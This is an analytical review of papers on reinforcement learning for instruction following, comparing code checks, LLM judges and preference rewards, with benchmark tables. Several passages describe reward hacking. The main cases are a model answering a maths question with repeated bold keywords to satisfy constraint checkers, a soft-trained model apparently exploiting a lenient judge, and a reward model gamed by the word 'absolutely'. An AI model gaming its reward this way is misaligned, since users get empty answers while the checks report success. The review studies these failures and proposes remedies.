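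The paper's worked example is a request for a riddle of 600 to 700 words. The hard-only model gives less attention to those numbers than the starting model or the soft-only model. Zeng and colleagues call this efficient, but the model may simply be ignoring the length limit. They could test this by changing the numbers in the prompt and checking whether the length of the answer changes to match.

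The researchers also compare reward curves. The soft-only model earned about 4% more reward than the hard-only model during training but scored about 2% lower on tests, which they take as a sign that it was exploiting the judge. It may have been, but the two rewards measure different constraints, and a lenient judge gives high rewards from the start even without exploitation. Peng and colleagues also saw reward grow faster with a judge than with code, and suggested that the judge might be easier to hack. Yet their model trained with only the judge did far better on every benchmark in the comparison than the one trained with only code.

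### At most one soft constraint per prompt

Although Zeng and colleagues argue for hard constraints, they recommend a mixture of hard and soft ones, prepared with the same method that cut their training time. They first train briefly on all the data, for example for five epochs (passes through the dataset), and delete every prompt on which the model never earned a reward. Then they limit each remaining prompt to one soft constraint.

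The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show how much each step adds:

| Training data | IFEval | IFBench | CFBench | FollowBench | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 80.8 | 31.6 | 49 | 69.0 | 57.9 |
| Mixed | 78.4 | 29.6 | 51 | 69.1 | 57.3 |
| Mixed and filtered | 85.0 | 38.1 | 54 | 70.8 | 62.7 |
| Mixed, filtered, one soft constraint at most | 87.3 | 40.1 | 57 | 70.9 | 64.8 |

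These are the best results in the paper for this model, and the gains are larger than any difference between hard-only and mixed data. The recipe also worked on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, where the average rose from 62.0 to 70.6 and the CFBench score from 57 to 65. In an appendix, the researchers accept that a wide range of constraints is useful if the reward is accurate enough. That view fits these results better than the paper's title, *Precision over Diversity*, does.

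Filtering adds 5.5 points to the average, compared with 2.1 for the limit on soft constraints. Zeng and colleagues say that filtering removes noise from impossible constraints. But prompts on which every answer fails give GRPO no training signal, so they waste steps without adding noise. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the filtered run spends its steps on prompts the model can learn from.

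Peng and colleagues derived the constraints from existing answers, so most prompts should have at least one good answer, and "impossible" is also too strong a word for many of the deleted ones. The filter removes prompts that are too hard for this model at this stage, along with any that a faulty checker always fails.

Zeng and colleagues didn't filter the hard-only data, so we don't know whether adding one soft constraint per prompt beats using none. Filtered hard-only data might do just as well on IFEval and IFBench, but it would be more interesting to know whether it could also reach 57 on CFBench.

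The limit on soft constraints makes the judge's task easier, but it also shortens the prompts and makes a full pass more likely, so fewer groups consist entirely of failures. Keeping all the soft constraints and judging them one at a time would show whether the judge's accuracy is what matters, but would require several times as many verdicts.

### Later combinations

The papers that followed mostly use both kinds of check, and none of those below repeats the disputed comparison.

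Hong and colleagues came close in July 2026 by training both Tulu 3 SFT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used their own dataset of about 31,000 instructions, 70% of them in Chinese. Each instruction has an average of 7.8 constraints, and 47% of the constraints are soft. The team trained on the soft constraints before the hard ones.

For the soft stage, they take an instruction and delete some of its soft constraints or reverse their meaning. A model then answers the original and the altered versions. If the original asks for a warm note, an altered version might ask for a cold one, and the answer to it becomes a negative example. Training raises

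exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s₁⁻) + … + exp(sₙ⁻))

where s⁺ is the score of the good answer and the other scores belong to the n negative examples. Each score is β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)], as in DPO, and with a single negative example the method is the same as DPO.

The hard stage uses GRPO with code checks, and the reward is the share of hard constraints met. As in the code-only run by Peng and colleagues, the reward doesn't count any soft constraints in the instruction. Hong and colleagues report gains on IFEval, IFBench and CFBench for both starting models, and found that both stages contributed. These results suggest that leaving soft constraints out of the reward needn't do serious damage if the model has already been trained on them, but they don't show how the hard stage would have affected the model's ability to follow them without that earlier training.

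Other evidence supports using code to check the instructions it can check. Ren and colleagues' model did worse on hard constraints without the rules, which they regard as protection against reward hacking. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* tested judges with and without code on RewardBench v2, which measures whether a reward picks the better answer. Adding code to a judge that already used a rubric and an overall score raised the total only from 84.7 to 85.1. Adding it to the overall score alone raised one of the six categories, presumably the one on precise instructions, from 61.8 to 66.4 and hardly changed the others. The experiment involved no training, but it suggests that code fixes a specific weakness in the judge and adds little elsewhere.

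*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training published in September, combines the two in much the same way. Python functions check the conditions that code can verify, and a judge handles conditions such as whether a meal suggestion respects a shellfish allergy the user mentioned several turns earlier. The answer earns a positive reward only if it meets every condition. That strictness makes sense for an allergy, because meeting a length requirement doesn't make up for a recipe the user can't safely eat.

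## Effects on open-ended answers

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues trained a Tulu 3 model on hard constraints. The model got much better at following unfamiliar constraints, but its answers to ordinary requests got worse. Its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's.

| Tulu 3 model (8B) | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
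|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 65.9 |
| After SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Finished Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR on hard constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

Training on hard constraints undid more than half of the 21.1 points that DPO had added to the AlpacaEval score. The researchers describe the harm to scores on other benchmarks as slight, which is fair for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but not for AlpacaEval.

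RLVR doesn't always have this effect. The finished Tulu 3 also went through RLVR, with rewards for maths as well as hard constraints, and its AlpacaEval score rose by a point. But that stage also improved its constraint following much less, adding 1.3 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench.

AlpacaEval's prompts don't have awkward constraints added to them, so the lower score suggests that the model answers worse even when it has no unusual instructions to follow.

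Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate answers to the IFEval and IFBench prompts from 1 to 10, considering qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They gave GPT-4.1 only the underlying request from each prompt, with the constraints removed. On both benchmarks, it rated the model's answers from before RLVR higher than those from after.

These ratings are harder to interpret. One example in the paper asks for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice. Such a recipe can use "the" only once, and a judge that hasn't seen the constraint will rate it as badly written. A model that meets more constraints could therefore get lower ratings even if its answers were as good as the constraints allow. A fairer test would show the judge the constraints and compare only answers that meet them.

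### An answer made of keywords

The flower-shop prompt leaves less room for doubt. The shop sells 20 pots a day at a profit of 40 yuan each, and every yuan off the price sells another 25 pots. If the shop cuts the price by x yuan, its daily profit is

(40 − x)(20 + 25x)

This is highest at x = 19.6, where the shop makes 10,404 yuan a day. Besides the 972 words and the five uses of "interview", the prompt requires the words "call", "implement", "physical" and "shoulder", and at least six highlighted sections.

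The answer that Pyatkin and colleagues print only repeats those five words in bold, over and over, with no calculation or price.

The reward permits this because each verification function checks one property of the text, and none checks the answer to the question. If the list of words is long enough, it meets all four constraints and earns 4 points, the same as a proper 972-word solution that includes all the keywords. A correct 100-word solution with no keywords or highlighting earns nothing.

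Repeating five words is also much easier than writing 972 sensible words about flower prices that include "shoulder". Sensible answers will miss a constraint more often, so repetitive ones will get higher rewards on average, and training will make them more probable. The term that keeps the model close to its reference copy works against this, since the copy would hardly ever write such a repetitive answer. But developers can switch that term off, as the researchers did when they trained base models.

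At least three of IFTrain's 29 types of training constraint tell the model to copy out the request or instruction and not to answer or follow it, and reward it for complying. Copying is the right response to those prompts, but practising it is unlikely to make a model more helpful on other prompts.

### A preference reward behind a gate

To fix this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model trained on preferences between answers. With V as the reward from the verification functions and S as the reward model's score, the final reward F is

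- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

They chose 7 because it was roughly the reward model's average score. Under this rule, an answer's general quality counts only if the answer meets some constraint.

Here are three possible answers to the flower-shop prompt, if each constraint met earns 1 point. The reward model's verdicts are invented.

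| Answer | V | Reward model's score | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution that meets all four constraints | 4 | Above 7 | 5 |
| Repeated keywords | 4 | Below 7 | 3.5 |
| Correct solution in 100 words that meets none | 0 | Above 7 | 0 |

The full solution now scores 1.5 points higher than the repeated keywords. It would still score higher if it missed one constraint (a reward of 4), but not if it missed two (a reward of 3).

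When a prompt has only one constraint, the gate offers less protection. A cold condolence note under 80 words gets a reward of 0.5, more than the 0 given to a good note of 85 words. Suppose a model writes eight notes: two short and good, two short and cold, and four too long. With the program's reward alone, GRPO gives every short note an advantage of +1. With the gated reward, the good short notes get about +1.68, the cold short ones −0.15 and the long ones −0.76, so training no longer favours the cold notes. But if all four short notes are cold, they get +1 again, because no better note in the group passes the length check.

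The gated reward brought the AlpacaEval score back to 31.6, recovering most of the loss. The IFEval score was 86.1, still 5 points above the starting model's. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the model scored only 30, compared with 44.6 for the model trained without the preference reward, so it kept less than a quarter of that model's gain.

The two runs also differed in other ways, so this isn't an exact measure of how much IFBench performance was given up for better answers. The gated run lasted 1,100 steps and sampled 8 answers per prompt, while the standard settings were about 2,000 steps and 16 answers. Less training on constraints could explain both the smaller gain on IFBench and some of the higher AlpacaEval score. In the researchers' comparison of GRPO with DPO, which used no preference reward, the same starting model also scored only 30.6 on IFBench. An AlpacaEval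 score for that run would help a lot here, but the paper doesn't give one.

A reward model can also be exploited. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested this by adding a bonus to a reward model's score whenever an answer contained the word "absolutely". After 100 training steps, the word appeared in about 95% of answers. The gate should limit such tricks, since a score far above 7 earns no more than a score just above it. But a trick that lifts a poor answer over the threshold would still be rewarded.

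Dropping the program checks altogether can instead make a model worse at following checkable instructions. When Bhaskar and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on preference rewards alone, its AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.5 to 58.7, but its IFEval score fell from 72.3 to 57.1. They attribute the drop to the reward model's difficulty in detecting whether an answer obeys an instruction such as "do not use commas". A program can check this easily, which is a good reason to keep some program-verified data even if general quality matters most.

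### Where general quality held up

Peng and colleagues conclude that their training doesn't harm general abilities. They tested VerIF, their combined reward, on two models:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | GSM8K | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT | 7.9 → 22.0 | 6.3 → 7.0 | 78.8 → 83.4 | 11.4 → 12.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.6 → 15.5 | 5.7 → 5.9 | 87.0 → 90.0 | 35.0 → 33.6 |

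They suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens patterns a model already has, while SFT makes it memorise new ones and forget old ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pyatkin and colleagues also used reinforcement learning and their model got much worse on AlpacaEval.

The starting points probably matter more. Tulu 3 SFT had not been through preference training, so its score could rise a lot but not fall far. Its final score of 22.0 is still well below the 39.9 that Peng and colleagues measured for the finished Tulu 3. The model that lost 12 points in the other experiment had already been through DPO, and the points it lost were mostly gains from DPO.

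The judge may have helped too. Many of VerInstruct's constraints concern content and style, so an answer that meets them will usually relate to the request. A list of repeated keywords would fail most of them. Peng and colleagues didn't report an AlpacaEval score for the run that used only code, so we can't tell whether the judge made the difference. But the distilled reasoning model had the same judge, and its AlpacaEval score fell slightly.

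General scores also held up after training on AutoIF data. When Qwen2-72B-Instruct trained on AutoIF data it had generated itself, its scores rose from 80.8 to 81.2 on MMLU, from 87.9 to 88.2 on GSM8K and from 73.8 to 75.0 on HumanEval, a coding test. It also improved by about a point on C-Eval, a Chinese knowledge test. All four tests have definite right answers, so the scores are little evidence of how well the model handles open-ended requests, such as writing a letter or giving advice.

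Tests like these would have missed most of the damage to the Tulu 3 model, which lost 12.2 points on AlpacaEval but only 1.1 on GSM8K and 2.3 on MMLU. AutoIF may well have avoided the problem, since it filters its SFT answers for relevance, but its published scores can't confirm this.

### Later checks on the trade-off

Two papers from 2026 suggest that the fall on AlpacaEval wasn't limited to one model. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) compared publicly released models before and after RLVR. After RLVR, the models met more constraints but gave worse answers. The paper also found that frontier models could get full credit on benchmarks of hard constraints for responses with little substance, so a high score on such a benchmark doesn't show that a model has answered the questions.

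The proposed remedy, CALIF, adds a bonus to the program's reward based on how probable the answer is under the frozen reference model when the prompt contains only the request. A list of repeated keywords is a very improbable answer to a question about flower prices, so its bonus should be low. CALIF needs neither a judge nor a reward model, and many GRPO setups already include the reference model, which limits the extra computation.

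A raw probability would be a poor measure of quality, though. It would favour bland answers and penalise the tiramisu recipe with no repeated words, since nobody writes recipes like that unless told to. Much therefore depends on how CALIF calibrates the bonus. Models trained with CALIF beat their starting versions in 40 of 45 comparisons across three benchmarks scored with rubrics. Those benchmarks test instruction following more broadly than programs can, but they don't measure general quality as AlpacaEval does.

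The other paper, *QUBRIC* (2026), proposes writing requests and rubrics together. For comparison, it also trained a model with RLVR on data like AutoIF's. That model did very well on IFEval (89.4) but got worse on Arena-Hard, and *QUBRIC* concludes that training on checkable constraints doesn't transfer to open-ended quality. This is more direct evidence about AutoIF's instructions than the original general scores, although AutoIF used SFT and DPO instead of RLVR.

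The rubric-trained model improved from 71.0 to 76.5 on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts and from 51.6 to 58.9 on its creative writing prompts, but lost 1.7 points on IFEval. When the researchers trained with rubrics but didn't rewrite the original requests, the model scored only 68.6 on the difficult prompts, below the 71.0 it started from. Evidently, a reward that covers more than countable constraints can still make a model worse at hard requests.

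### Does training on maths have the same effect?

Maths is the other common source of checkable training data, and researchers have tested its effect on chat more carefully. Bhaskar and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a short round of SFT, then trained it on chat prompts with a preference reward, on maths problems with a reward computed by a program, or on both, one after the other. Each run lasted 120 steps. The table shows the results for the version that reasons before it answers. WildBench scores run from −100 to 100, where 0 means the answers are about as good as GPT-4's.

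| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None after SFT | 18.8 | 29.7 | −1.6 |
| Maths only | 24.7 | 28.5 | −1.8 |
| Chat and maths | 24.0 | 39.0 | 33.2 |
| Chat only | 19.4 | 52.3 | 38.1 |

Training on maths alone barely changed the chat scores, at least over 120 steps. The version that answers directly showed much the same pattern, losing 1.5 points on AlpacaEval and gaining 3.2 on WildBench.

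The mixture kept almost all of the maths gain and a good part of the chat gain. Its AlpacaEval score was well below the score from chat-only training, but the mixture had only about half as many training steps on chat prompts, which could explain the gap even if the two kinds of data don't conflict.

Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that existing models trained on maths are weak at chat. For example, a Qwen2.5-7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project scored 4.9 on WildBench, compared with 22.2 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was trained to chat. This doesn't show that maths training made the model worse at chat, because SimpleRL-Zoo started from the base Qwen2.5-7B, which scored −65.8.

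Maths training does seem to weaken a model's grip on hard constraints. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, built a benchmark of 420 maths problems with added constraints that programs check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. They trained four base models on maths in several ways. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of problems on which it met every constraint and its average score on maths benchmarks:

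| Training | Every constraint met | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| SFT on worked solutions | 7.9 | 23.1 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 7.6 | 32.8 |
| RLVR only | 10.5 | 28.4 |
| RLVR with a small format reward | 14.5 | 24.8 |

A format reward of just 0.1 for using the markers that separate reasoning from the answer prevented most of the fall seen with RLVR alone. With RLVR alone, the other three models solved between two and eight fewer problems out of 420, which could easily be noise. Fu and colleagues call the decline slight but consistent, but these results support "slight" better than "consistent".

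Part of the decline may come from longer reasoning. When the researchers continued training a small reasoning model with a limit of about 1,000 tokens per response, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 17.1% to 19.0%, but the model got worse at maths. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, that share fell to 14.3% and the model got better at maths. The researchers suspect that a long chain of reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. In support of this, repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning raised the share of Qwen3-32B's responses that met every constraint from 43.8% to 59.3%, although the share of correct solutions fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

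Models are even worse at following instructions about the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025), from Together AI and Stanford, asked open reasoning models to reason in a particular language, format or length. Even the best model complied in fewer than 25% of its reasoning traces, and compliance fell further on harder tasks. These models had trained on much more than maths, so the result doesn't show what caused the problem.

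The maths experiments are only partly relevant to instruction data because the two rewards check different things. A maths reward checks the answer to the user's question, while a hard-constraint reward checks only the conditions attached to the question. With a maths reward, the flower-shop model would have had to find the 19.6 yuan, and repeating "shoulder" would not have increased its reward. The flat chat scores after maths training therefore do not show that training on word limits and keywords is equally harmless.

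The mixing result is more relevant because it shows that a model can learn from a program on some prompts and from a preference reward on others, without combining the two in one score. Developers could do the same with instruction data, using program checks for requests that contain hard constraints and a preference reward for requests that don't. None of these experiments tried that with IFTrain or AutoIF data, so it is still unknown whether it would preserve more of the IFBench gain than the gated reward did.
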